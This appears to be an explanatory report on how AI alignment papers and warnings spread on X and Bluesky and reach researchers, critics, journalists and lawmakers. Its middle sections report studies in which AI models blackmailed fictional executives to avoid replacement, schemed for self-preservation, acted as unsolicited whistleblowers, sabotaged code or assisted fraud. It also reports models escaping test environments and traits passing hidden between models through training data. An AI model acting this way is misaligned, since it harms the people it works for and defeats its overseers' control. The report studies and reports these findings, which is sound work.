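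Users were four times as likely to like a post that appeared first in Skygest as one that never appeared above fifth. Skygest sorts posts by time, so the difference did not come from the program putting better posts at the top. But part of it may have come from people who opened the feed just after a friend announced a paper, intending to like it. Greenwood and Garg note that only a randomized experiment could rule this out.

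Studies of older mailing lists also suggest that position matters, though by less. Greenwood and Garg cite research finding that physics papers at the top of arXiv's daily emails received over 50% more citations. Economists found that the working paper listed first in the National Bureau of Economic Research's emails received 33% more views and 27% more citations. The economics result is better evidence that position itself made the difference, because the senders regarded the order as random.

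Readers also liked more paper posts after they started using Skygest. Greenwood and Garg compared the week before each person's first visit with the week after it for 796 people who were already liking both paper posts and other posts. The average share of likes that went to paper posts rose by 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.0). On average, people liked about half a paper post more per week.

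Looking at the share of likes helps rule out that people just became more active on Bluesky, but a growing interest in research could still have led someone both to try Skygest and to like more papers. One week is also too short to show whether the change lasted.

Among Bluesky posts with arXiv links, AI and machine learning papers made up a larger share of what Skygest users saw and liked than of what people posted. Papers in arXiv's "Computers and Society" category also did well relative to how many were posted, while quantum physics papers attracted fewer likes. The announcement about deception in language models would therefore find interested readers on Bluesky.

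These results do not show that AI papers are popular with Bluesky users in general. Greenwood and Garg, who both work in computing, advertised the feed through their own contacts and relied on word of mouth, so their first users probably included unusually many computer scientists. The audience was also small, and people liked fewer than 1% of the paper posts they saw.

Before comparing fields, Greenwood and Garg removed posts by bots, which made up about 96% of all Bluesky posts with arXiv links. Many of these bots post every new paper in a particular category. Skygest users had seen over 39% of the posts by people at least once.

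### Which platform carries more papers

Altmetrics count how often a paper is mentioned on social media, in the news and in policy documents. Altmetric, a company owned by Digital Science, collects many of them. Greenwood and Garg cite its estimate that, on most days in March 2025, Bluesky had at least as many links to published research as X did.

X has a large lead in another study, *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (Arroyo-Machado, Robinson-Garcia and Torres-Salinas, 2025). It examined 14,497 papers published between January 2024 and March 2025 in seven journals, three covering all sciences and four covering library and information science. The table shows Altmetric's figures for the three general journals.

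| Journal | Accounts mentioning each paper on X, average | Accounts mentioning each paper on Bluesky, average | X accounts for every Bluesky account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 133.4 | 27.6 | 4.8 |
| Science | 68.3 | 15.1 | 4.5 |
| PNAS | 18.7 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the dates. For ten of the fifteen months in the journal study, few academics were using Bluesky. Weekly Bluesky mentions of papers in Nature rose from 440 in early November 2024 to 1,412 by the middle of the month and stayed high afterwards. *Are there stars in Bluesky?* (Arroyo-Machado, Robinson-Garcia and Torres-Salinas, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that in five of the seven journals, X still had 88% to 97% of the accounts mentioning that November's papers. By March 2025, the gap between the two platforms was much smaller.

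For papers published from November 2024 onward, Bluesky had more accounts than X in two of the library science journals, with 65% in one and 56% in the other. The two journals published only 255 papers between them during the whole study, so a few enthusiastic readers could change these percentages considerably.

The size of X's lead also depends on the counting method. Besides using Altmetric's data, Arroyo-Machado and colleagues searched Bluesky themselves. They found at least one mention for 92% of papers in Nature, compared with 51% in Altmetric's data, but an average of 6.9 mentions per paper, compared with Altmetric's 27.6. By their count, X's lead for Nature was about 19 to one, rather than the five to one in Altmetric's data. Because the two counts of the same papers differ so much, neither measures Bluesky's share precisely.

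Both data sources also miss much of the discussion of machine learning. None of the seven journals specializes in it, and researchers in the field publish mainly through preprints and conferences. Arroyo-Machado and colleagues searched for papers by DOI, the permanent identifier that journals assign, which many machine learning conference papers don't have. AI companies publish some research only on their own websites.

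When Arroyo-Machado and colleagues collected their data, Altmetric counted a Bluesky post only if it linked directly to a paper. If someone posts a chart from the deception paper without linking to the paper and starts a long argument, this method misses the argument. Counts based on links would also miss many discussions on X if people there leave out links to protect their reach.

Counting arXiv links would capture more machine learning papers, but it would greatly overstate human discussion on Bluesky unless the count excluded bots. A fair comparison would also need to exclude bots on X, match different versions of each paper, and find posts that discuss a paper without linking to it.

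Both counts end in March 2025, and Bluesky has lost many of its active users since then. Its share of paper mentions may have fallen too, unless researchers stayed.

Even an accurate count of mentions would not measure how many people read a paper or were influenced by it. Greenwood and Garg cite an experiment in which leading science communicators promoted some papers on Twitter. People downloaded those papers about three times as often, but the increase in citations three years later was not statistically significant. A post can still help a paper's author. In another experiment, well-known economists retweeted randomly chosen papers by academic job seekers, and women whose papers they retweeted received 0.9 more job offers on average.

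### How people write about science on each platform

If Bluesky has more academics and X has a more general audience, people might write about science differently on the two platforms. Atanasov (2026) tested this with English-language posts from the same period that mentioned "science," 8,697 from Bluesky and 348,900 from X.

| Measure | X | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| Posts classified as academic | 12.7% | 16.6% |
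| School grade needed to read the post, by a standard formula | 9.07 | 10.02 |
| Average length in words | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| Average words per sentence | 14.54 | 15.98 |
| Share of words that are complex | 9.2% | 10.8% |

Posts on X also addressed readers as "you" more often, while those on Bluesky used words such as "I" and "we" more and were more likely to stay within one discipline. Atanasov thinks this fits a pattern in which scientists on Bluesky talk more to their peers and people on X try harder to reach outsiders.

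The differences between the platforms are modest. The average Bluesky post was about one school grade harder to read than the average X post, and more than four in five posts on each platform were not academic. The sample was also limited to posts containing the word "science," which many machine learning researchers don't use when announcing a paper, and it could include complaints about school science lessons.

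Atanasov did not measure who read the posts. A plainly written post on X might reach only other researchers, and a technical one on Bluesky might reach a journalist. The same announcement posted on both platforms would have the same reading level but could reach very different readers. The difference in style could also come from different people posting on each platform, even if no author changes style between them.

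## Reaching capabilities researchers and two kinds of skeptic

Alignment researchers particularly want to reach capabilities researchers, who mainly work on making AI systems more powerful, because these researchers can respond to a paper by changing how they train a model. Alignment researchers also want to persuade two groups of skeptics that have little in common. Risk skeptics accept that AI is powerful or useful but doubt that it could cause a catastrophe. AI critics object to the harm AI does now, such as to artists or workers, or think its abilities are oversold.

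The same result can put off risk skeptics and AI critics for different reasons. If researchers at an AI company report that a model lied to avoid being shut down, a risk skeptic will probably ask whether the test resembled anything that happens in practice. An AI critic may suspect the company of advertising, because a machine that can scheme sounds more impressive than one that predicts text. A more realistic test might persuade the risk skeptic, but it would not give the critic a reason to think a future catastrophe deserves more attention than an illustrator's lost income.

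### Where the three audiences are

Staff at the large AI laboratories do much of their public talking on X. Many risk skeptics post there too, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued in a 2023 essay that AI would not kill off humanity. *AI discourse analyzed* describes five camps on X, one of which wants human-level AI quickly and another of which wants AI models to be openly available. Many members of these two camps are presumably risk skeptics.

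AI critics are easier to find on Bluesky. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute begins its profile there with "AI is not inevitable." The profile also lists Mastodon and LinkedIn addresses, but none for X.

Many people do not fit this pattern. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has a Bluesky account, argued in a public debate in 2023 that AI was not an existential threat. She has also questioned how well language models understand what they write, so she shares some views with both kinds of skeptic. Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, is also on Bluesky, according to Flashes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who argues that language models are oversold, built a large following on X.

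Some alignment researchers have Bluesky accounts and, if they use them, could share papers with the critics there. One Flashes list includes Leon Lang, a PhD candidate at the University of Amsterdam, and Mikhail Samin, who campaigns for global regulation of AI. Another includes Jan Kulveit, who studies alignment and threats to humanity's survival.

It may be easier to criticize AI on X than to praise it on Bluesky. Gruber thinks it is "way less inflammatory" to be skeptical of AI on X than to say on Bluesky that AI can be useful. That is one blogger's experience, but others have had similar trouble. In September 2025 the technology writer Anil Dash, who was trying to hold a careful conversation about AI on Bluesky, asked when people would try "any other tactic than condescending rants." Reece (2025) respected the attempt but thought AI had become so divisive that debate was counterproductive.

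An alignment paper does not fit neatly into such an argument, because it can be bad news about AI from people who think AI is extremely capable.

### Who argued about a paper on blackmail

On June 20, 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study in which AI models blackmailed people in fictional companies. It tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to company email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive dropped the plan. The study says Anthropic had seen no such behavior in real use, but it advises caution about giving models sensitive information with little human oversight.

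Aengus Lynch, one of the authors, explained the work in a thread on X, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes along with some of the responses in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. Lynch said it had taken hundreds of prompt attempts to get the models to blackmail anyone. The authors had to close off the alternatives one at a time, so that the chief executive was unreachable, employees had already failed to change the decision and the replacement was imminent.

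For capabilities researchers, the most useful part of the thread was probably that prompts refined on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also worked unchanged on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Engineers at those companies therefore could not dismiss the result as a quirk of Anthropic's training.

The objections differed between X, Bluesky and discussion forums. The table combines responses to the June paper with a May Bluesky thread about the Claude 4 system card, the testing report in which Anthropic first described the blackmail.

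| Objection | Where people raised it | Did an author answer there? |
|---|---|---|
| One line in the instructions may have caused the behavior | X, and later a forum exchange | Yes, Lynch answered on X |
| The scenarios are too unrealistic to matter | A blog and LessWrong | Yes, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic answered on LessWrong |
| The model's behavior might be justified | LessWrong, and Bluesky in a related form | Yes on LessWrong; unknown on Bluesky |
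| The AI agents that test the model might themselves be compromised | Bluesky | Unknown |

Wyatt Walls raised the first objection on X after finding that the model's self-preservation seemed to depend on a line about its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Another user, 1a3orn, mocked the authors for hinting at the behavior they wanted and then acting surprised. Lynch replied that "the behavior persists despite removing this line." A later critic also found that the line mattered. Lynch and the critics could both be right if removing the line makes blackmail less common without stopping it.

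That critic was Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, who called the research "deeply, offensively unserious." Nostalgebraist objected that the scenarios were contrived and that a model might have good reasons to resist a suspicious replacement. In a long reply on LessWrong, Hubinger accepted that the scenarios were unrealistic. He said the result still revealed a failure of training because Anthropic did not want its models to commit blackmail even in such scenarios.

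Nostalgebraist, a hostile reader, then rewrote the scenarios to resemble ordinary use more closely and to give the model less reason to distrust the replacement. Claude Opus 4 still often schemed to preserve itself, which Nostalgebraist had not expected and found "much more alarming" than the published results. Nostalgebraist reported that the main objection had largely failed, but still disagreed with Anthropic's account of what could go wrong.

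A related worry is that the models knew they were in a test and were playing along. When Claude had to say whether it thought the situation was real, it committed blackmail in 55% of the cases it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged to be tests. The opposite pattern would have been more likely if Claude had been acting out a story. However, a model may not report its beliefs accurately.

### The same findings on Bluesky and beyond

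Some Bluesky users also took the findings seriously. In *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (2025) read through the Claude 4 system card and compared it to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a ship's computer turns on its crew. The opening post got 41 likes.

Kellogg noticed that AI agents had done much of the testing. Anthropic had given them 207 instructions for investigating the model, and another program had searched 414 transcripts for surprising and drastic actions. Kellogg thought this was a sensible way to do a lot of tedious work but asked how anyone could know that the automated auditors had not been compromised. Alignment researchers might have found this question useful because it concerns the method's reliability.

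Kellogg also quoted Chris, another Bluesky user, who asked why people objected to a tool that reported unethical behavior when they would admire a human for doing so. In one test, Claude had discovered fraud at a fictional drug company and emailed regulators and a media outlet. Chris's question resembles the objection on LessWrong that a model's defiance can be justified.

No Anthropic employee appears in Kellogg's thread, but the archived version contains almost only Kellogg's own posts, so most replies would be missing. The comparison also cannot show that anybody on X failed to ask about the automated auditors, because Mowshowitz chose which responses to quote and the paper Lynch announced was not the document Kellogg had been reading.

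The discussions on the two platforms were partly connected. Kellogg recognized the whistleblowing from a tweet that a researcher had since deleted, so news of it had reached Bluesky users from X.

Readers who used neither platform could learn about the June paper from the press. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) covered it in Fortune three days after Lynch's thread. Its headline gave the highest rate in the study but not how much work had gone into producing the behavior, which the critics on X were arguing about.

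By early July the paper had reached scholars who use computers to study the humanities. Digital Humanities Now's *beware of geeks baring gifs* (2025) featured a post by a blogger who complained of "hyperbolic reaction" but accepted that the results deserved serious concern. The blogger concluded that AI models were not ready to act as autonomous agents. Anthropic gave similar advice about human oversight, so people can accept a paper's practical recommendation without sharing the researchers' fears about future AI.

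A less receptive commenter on a programmers' forum accused Anthropic of inventing a Hollywood plot to argue that nobody else should have the technology. Because the accusation is about the company's motives, changing the prompts would not answer it, but an independent replication by someone with no product to sell might, as Nostalgebraist's tests partly did.

The staff who trained Claude did not need X to learn about the problem. Anthropic says in a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog that it surfaced in a live assessment during Claude 4's training, and that the company has since changed its safety training considerably. Some of the original researchers also kept looking for failures in other companies' models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling data and coaching whistleblowers. Posts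 on X are more likely to matter to engineers at those other companies, who cannot read Anthropic's internal results.

### A thread that reached linguists

A paper can also spread beyond X without news coverage. In a 2025 thread on X, the alignment researcher Owain Evans explained what he and his colleagues call subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate data with no apparent connection to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect persisted after they filtered the data but disappeared when the teacher and student started from different base models.

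The Language Log post *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* recommended that the blog's readers, many of them interested in linguistics, read either the paper or Evans's thread. It included a link to the thread and a PDF of it, so people without an X account could read the explanation. They could not ask Evans questions on X, but they could comment on the blog or write to him.

Both papers benefited from someone who read X and wrote for a different audience, and their results were easy to retell. A paper that measures a small improvement in a safety technique may never attract such a writer.

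### How news of DeepSeek R1 spread on Bluesky

A study of Bluesky better shows how technical news spreads beyond specialists. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released R1 on January 20, 2025, and reported that the model matched leading language models at a small fraction of their training cost. A week later, the company's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value in a day.

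Huynh and colleagues searched for mentions of DeepSeek between January 1 and March 1 in posts by members of 17 groups they had found through starter packs. Their model counts an account as active from its first post about DeepSeek until 24 hours pass without another. An account can become active because people it follows are active or because of news from elsewhere:

rate of becoming active = β × (number of active accounts followed) + μ

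Here β measures how strongly each active contact influences the account, and μ measures the effect of outside news. To estimate μ for January 27, Huynh and colleagues looked only at people who did not follow any already active member of their group, because contacts in the group could not have prompted them to post. The researchers then compared the rate at which these people posted that day with the rate at a quieter time.

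They also calculated how well the topic spread within each group:

R₀ = (β / γ) × λ

Here γ is the rate at which accounts stop being active, and λ is higher in networks whose links can amplify activity more. Discussion can keep growing through a group's own links if R₀ is above 1, but below 1 it dies out without further outside news. For AI researchers, β/γ was about 0.0088 and λ was 155.3, giving an R₀ of 1.37. Activists opposed to AI had a higher β/γ, about 0.0286, but a λ of only 37.9, giving an R₀ of 1.08.

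| Group | Accounts | Share that posted about DeepSeek | Effect of outside news on January 27, compared with a quiet period | Peak R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 1,826 | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 |
| Computer science | 2,822 | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| Activists in favor of AI | 349 | 19.8% | 112 times | 1.81 |
| Activists opposed to AI | 588 | 16.0% | 110 times | 1.08 |
| Economics | 3,302 | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
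| Artists who reject AI | 2,398 | 1.2% | Too few repeat posters | Too few repeat posters |

After the release on January 20, discussion rose slightly in the AI research, general AI, computer science and engineering groups. Groups further from the subject barely reacted until January 27. In most groups with enough data, activity peaked about a day and a half after that.

This suggests that outsiders learned about R1 mainly from the news, not from the specialists who had been discussing it for a week. Authors who want to reach outsiders may therefore benefit more from one journalist than from many reposts by colleagues. The figure for AI researchers was only 19, probably because they had already been talking about DeepSeek, which would make the jump on January 27 look smaller.

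Activists opposed to AI were more likely than AI researchers to post about DeepSeek, one of the year's biggest AI stories, but very few of the artists critical of AI did (about 29). The activists evidently follow AI news, at least the biggest stories. An alignment researcher would have more trouble interesting the artists.

The week's delay is weak evidence that economists heard about R1 late. Some may have heard about it on January 20 and had nothing to say. The fall in share prices on January 27 gave economists a reason to discuss a model that might not have interested them before. The study counted posts, so it could not detect people who read about R1 without posting.

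The measure of spread within groups is also uncertain. The model allows outside news to have an unusual effect only on January 27, so it attributes the specialists' earlier response to their contacts even if they read DeepSeek's own announcement. It also counts people who return to the subject as new participants, which made the estimated number of participants in the general AI group 2.39 times too high. Huynh and colleagues warn that this error may inflate β more in some groups than in others. They also point out that starter packs favor prominent accounts.

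R1 was a product that people could download, and it visibly affected the stock market. Few alignment papers have anything comparable. Huynh and colleagues also did not study X, so their results do not show whether outsiders there heard sooner.

### What the small overlap between groups means

The AI research packs included 3.9% of activists opposed to AI (about 23 people) and 8.9% of activists in favor of it (about 31 of 349). The low figure for opponents doesn't necessarily mean that they and the researchers are isolated from each other. Most people who campaign about AI, on either side, are not AI researchers, so there is little reason to put them in a pack of researchers.

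An activist can follow dozens of researchers without being in any of their starter packs. Huynh and colleagues published figures only for links within each group, so the 3.9% does not measure how many activists read researchers' posts. Counting follows from activists to researchers, and how often those activists replied to or shared the researchers' papers, would be much more informative.

### Whether opponents are moving to separate platforms

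Some people think Bluesky's users have become too similar to argue with one another. In June 2025 the investor Mark Cuban complained on the platform that a "lack of diversity of thought" was hurting it, according to Fortune (2025). He missed its earlier exchanges about politics and news, and he shared a Washington Post column arguing that Bluesky's left-leaning bubble harmed liberal causes.

*Politics and Polarization on Bluesky* (Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues, 2025) partly supports him. The researchers collected nearly all public activity on the platform from December 17, 2024 to May 2025, narrowed it to about 44 million English-language posts that had been reposted at least once, and classified 13% of those as political. For each of ten topics, they used a language model to classify which side each user was on, based on up to ten posts the user had written or shared.

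On several topics, almost everyone who took a side took the same one. In discussions of Donald Trump's administration, 82% of users opposed it, 1% supported it, and the rest were neutral. The figures for Elon Musk were nearly the same. Salloum and colleagues suggest that people with different political views may be settling on different platforms, so they clash less often but agree no more than before. They offer this as only one possible interpretation. They had no data from X and did not track users between platforms.

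AI did not fit the pattern. The language model classified 72% of users in the AI discussions as neutral and put 27% on the larger side and 2% on the smaller side (figures rounded). The larger side was probably critical, since many posts expressed worries about AI. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with what Tangermann calls Bluesky's "notoriously anti-AI user base." Many users blocked Attie, but most of them had never seen a post from it, as Applied Humanism's *What 143,000 Blocks Actually Mean* (2026) points out.

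The estimated share of neutral users may be too high, because the language model often labeled shared headlines neutral and sometimes missed sarcasm. A user who shared only headlines about AI companies stealing art might have counted as neutral. Salloum and colleagues spot-checked the labels but did not validate them on a large scale.

They also grouped users by who reposted whom, regardless of their opinions. Users discussing AI split into two groups that rarely reposted each other. On a scale where higher values mean more separation, these groups scored 0.94, the highest average of any topic with more than one group. Yet most users in both groups were neutral, 93% in one and 70% in the other. So people can use the same platform, hold similar views on AI and still see few of each other's posts. Blocklists, like the ones that included Hugging Face staff, can separate people further.

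Earlier studies that Salloum and colleagues cite, including one of Twitter in 2011, repeatedly found political opponents in separate, tight clusters within the same platform. If opponents already shared little of each other's material on Twitter, moving some of them to Bluesky would change less than the idea that people sort themselves by platform suggests. Most academics who joined Bluesky also kept their X accounts, and X still has both people who want to stop AI development and people who want to speed it up.

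The best evidence for sorting between the platforms therefore concerns opinions of Trump and Musk. Those opinions may affect where AI critics post, but they are a poor predictor of whether they would read an alignment paper.

### Whether sharing a platform brought skeptics to the research

Before the split, skeptics sometimes engaged with alignment arguments on social media, so there was some debate for the split to disrupt. In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in a Facebook thread with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Russell argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal otherwise. LeCun thought designers could easily prevent this and remained unconvinced. The thread was not about a paper, but *Agentic Misalignment* later tested the same argument with actual models.

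AI critics also responded to safety advocates before most academics had a Bluesky account. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues said in a statement that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and neglected the harm AI companies were already doing. Nearly everyone involved could still have met on Twitter, so separate platforms did not create this disagreement.

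These examples show that skeptics knew the main arguments, but not that many read alignment papers or that Twitter prompted those who did. Twitter could still have helped in less visible ways. For example, an AI critic might have come across a useful alignment paper there by accident, much as the geneticist Kevin Mitchell met computer scientists on the site.

The split has probably done little so far to reduce alignment authors' reach among capabilities researchers and risk skeptics, because many people in all three groups still use X. Alignment authors are more likely to have lost reach among AI critics who stopped reading X. Researchers could estimate this loss by counting how often critics who were active on Twitter before 2022 replied to alignment papers then, and how often they did so after joining Bluesky. The count would have to include hostile replies, since Nostalgebraist's replies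 were hostile at first.

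## Reaching policymakers and their staff

Few legislators have time to read research papers, and their staff may not have much more. In September 2026 the top Democrat on one congressional committee, quoted anonymously in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), said it "would be a waste" for staff to learn about AI in depth when a specialist committee could "do that work for me." An alignment result is therefore more likely to reach lawmakers through someone who knows the paper and can explain it briefly.

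### From a paper to a lawmaker's office

Suppose a Senate aide is drafting rules for testing AI models when the researcher in the earlier example publishes the paper on detecting deception. The aide could hear about the paper in several ways.

| Route | How the aide learns of the result | Where the choice of platform matters |
|---|---|---|
| A post | The aide sees the announcement | Throughout, because the aide has to use the same platform as the author |
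| A journalist | A reporter notices the paper and writes an article | In reaching the reporter |
| A think tank or advocacy group | An analyst puts the result in a briefing | In reaching the analyst |
| A government scientist or adviser | A specialist explains the paper to the aide | Probably little, if the specialist already follows new papers |
| A hearing | A witness describes the result to a committee | Perhaps in who gets an invitation |

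An aide can read a reporter's article without using X or Bluesky. The platform matters earlier, when the reporter is looking for something to write about. Authors can also email a reporter, an analyst or an aide, but a student with no contacts in Washington depends more on somebody noticing their post about a paper.

Some governments employ people who can judge a paper for themselves. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department has its own AI safety researchers. In Britain, an author could reach Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute on Bluesky in 2025.

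The testimony at a congressional hearing depends heavily on whom each party invites. Congressional committees held four hearings on AI in one week of September 2025, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). At one of them, on whether federal law should override state AI laws, the Republicans' three witnesses came from the think tanks R Street and the Stimson Center and from the University of Texas, and all three witnesses supported overriding state laws. A researcher who wants a result mentioned at such a hearing may need to reach the policy experts whom a party already trusts.

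### Journalists and news commentators

In early 2025, X was still the main platform for people who comment on the news, although many had also joined Bluesky. Pew Research Center's *Bluesky has caught on with many news influencers, but X remains popular* tracked 500 "news influencers," people who regularly post about current events and have at least 100,000 followers on a large platform. Some are journalists and others work independently.

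By March 2025, 43% of them had a Bluesky account, up from 21% before the 2024 US election, and 82% had an X account. Only 6% were on Bluesky but not X, while 46% were on X but not Bluesky.

The influencers also posted much more often on X. In the first three months of 2025, 83% of those with an X account posted there at least four days a week, while 31% of those with a Bluesky account did so on Bluesky. Given the shares who had accounts, this implies that about 68% of all the influencers posted on X most days and about 13% on Bluesky.

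Pew chose its sample from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, so it missed anyone who had become prominent only on Bluesky. During the study, the share of Bluesky account holders who posted in a given week rose from 54% in early January to 66% in late March, while the share on X fell from 92% to 87%. Pew's figures end too early to show whether news influencers were among the users Bluesky later lost.

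These figures measure posting, but reporters can find stories on a platform without posting there. When the Guardian stopped posting from its official X accounts in November 2024, it said its reporters could still use the site to gather news. In January 2025, more than 60 German-speaking universities and research institutions announced that they were leaving X. They closed their official accounts, but individual professors could stay.

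### A resignation that lawmakers noticed

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a seven-post thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a very large collection of text, first at OpenAI and then, for a few months at most, at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

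The first post had 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026), and 169 million by September 13, according to the technology blogger paddo (*I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). An Associated Press story on MPR News (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026) gave the early figure as more than 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person can account for several.

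Similar warnings had reached far fewer people than Coxon's post. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two earlier resignation posts on X. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. Posting on X therefore does not by itself explain Coxon's reach.

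paddo thinks the replies made the difference. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had earlier defended its blackmail study on LessWrong, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. Because these colleagues were already active on X, they could confirm the warning in public within hours. The same thread on Bluesky would probably have drawn fewer such replies.

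Lichtenberg points instead to the public mood. Opposition to data centers had grown sharply during 2026, and people who disliked the AI industry may have been more willing to believe the warning. Chance could also have played a part, since people tend to repeat claims they see others repeating. Lichtenberg notes that true and false warnings can both spread this way, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

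### How much of the news coverage began on X

Fischer and Mills credit the posts by Coxon and Hubinger with starting the news coverage, but according to paddo, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the first post in his thread. Paddo also reports that three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had feared AI long before joining the companies and that an organized network helped plan the publicity, but he accepts that Coxon's fears seem sincere. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and many of its members worry about AI. paddo replies that anyone leaving with a message would arrange press coverage, and that this does not explain why people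 still working at the companies agreed.

It is impossible to say how far the thread would have traveled without the Journal story. The two probably helped each other, because reporters could point to a post with millions of views and people on X could point to a story in a major newspaper. An alignment author who posted a similar thread without having spoken to a reporter would be copying only part of what Coxon did.

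### What lawmakers said and did

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Solender reports that most were Democrats and a handful were Republicans. According to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), the response was broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff, and it included lawmakers who are seldom very active in debates about AI.

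The table lists some of the responses and where the lawmakers made them. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports Cantwell's post.

| Lawmaker | Response | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, Republican | Called for a special session of Congress on AI | X |
| Rep. Nathaniel Moran, Republican | Called for careful policymaking because "we need AI to flourish" | X |
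| Sen. Bernie Sanders, independent | Announced a coming bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | X |
| Sen. Maria Cantwell, Democrat | Raised concerns about a bipartisan Senate bill | X |
| Sen. Ted Cruz, Republican | Pointed to a bill he was working on to address "catastrophic risks" | *The View*, a television program |
| Rep. Johnny Olszewski, Democrat | Said Congress should "act with urgency" | Axios |

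Lichtenberg reports that in Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

Some lawmakers were unmoved. The unnamed committee Democrat who did not want to spend staff time on AI said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, according to Solender. The House had only four meeting days left before the November election, and many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won a majority.

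Of the possible effects on legislation, the clearest was on a bill that Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) repeats a Semafor report in which people familiar with the talks said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. But Thune had told Reuters in late July, more than a month before the thread, that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while," so the resignation cannot be the whole explanation.

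The thread may still have sped up the talks. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Rozen reports that four days later they were discussing a "duty of care," which would let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products and demand proof that the companies were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

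President Trump said the same day that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign such a bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election.

Lawmakers also had other reasons to act in those weeks. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. Then, within a week of Coxon's thread, leaders of several large AI companies called for a slowdown. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says the executives' statements added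 to the surge in public attention. Nobody can cleanly separate the thread's effect from the effects of these other events.

### Whether any research traveled with the warning

In the widely quoted parts of the thread, Coxon relied on three years of experience inside the companies and on what colleagues had said in private, and cited no research papers.

Marks came closer to discussing research in a supporting post. He wrote that AI systems often seriously misbehave, giving the escapes from test environments as an example, and that existing methods can "nudge" models toward better behavior but cannot reliably make them do what people intend. Readers would learn a main conclusion of alignment research from the post, but not of any study behind it. Marks linked only to the employees' open letter from July.

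The pattern was much the same when advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders on September 16. They based their case on the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and cited no papers, although one signatory, FAR.AI, does alignment research and publishes papers itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also signed, published the letter (ARI, 2026).

That choice is understandable, because a senator can grasp that a model broke into a real company's computers more easily than the result of an experiment set in a fictional company. A real incident also avoids the objection critics had raised against Anthropic's blackmail study, that researchers designed the scenario to produce bad behavior.

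Papers may become more useful once lawmakers have agreed on a general approach. Rozen could not find out what the Senate negotiators meant by "reasonable" precautions. Officials enforcing such a rule would have to decide, for example, whether a company should test its models for deception and which tests are good enough. A paper comparing several tests might help them decide, whereas a viral thread would help little.

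### Influence without a viral post

A year earlier, advocacy groups had influenced Congress mainly by finding arguments that mattered to particular senators. In mid-2025, Senator Ted Cruz was pushing for a moratorium on state AI regulation. He tied it to federal grants for AI and broadband to satisfy the rules on what a budget bill can contain.

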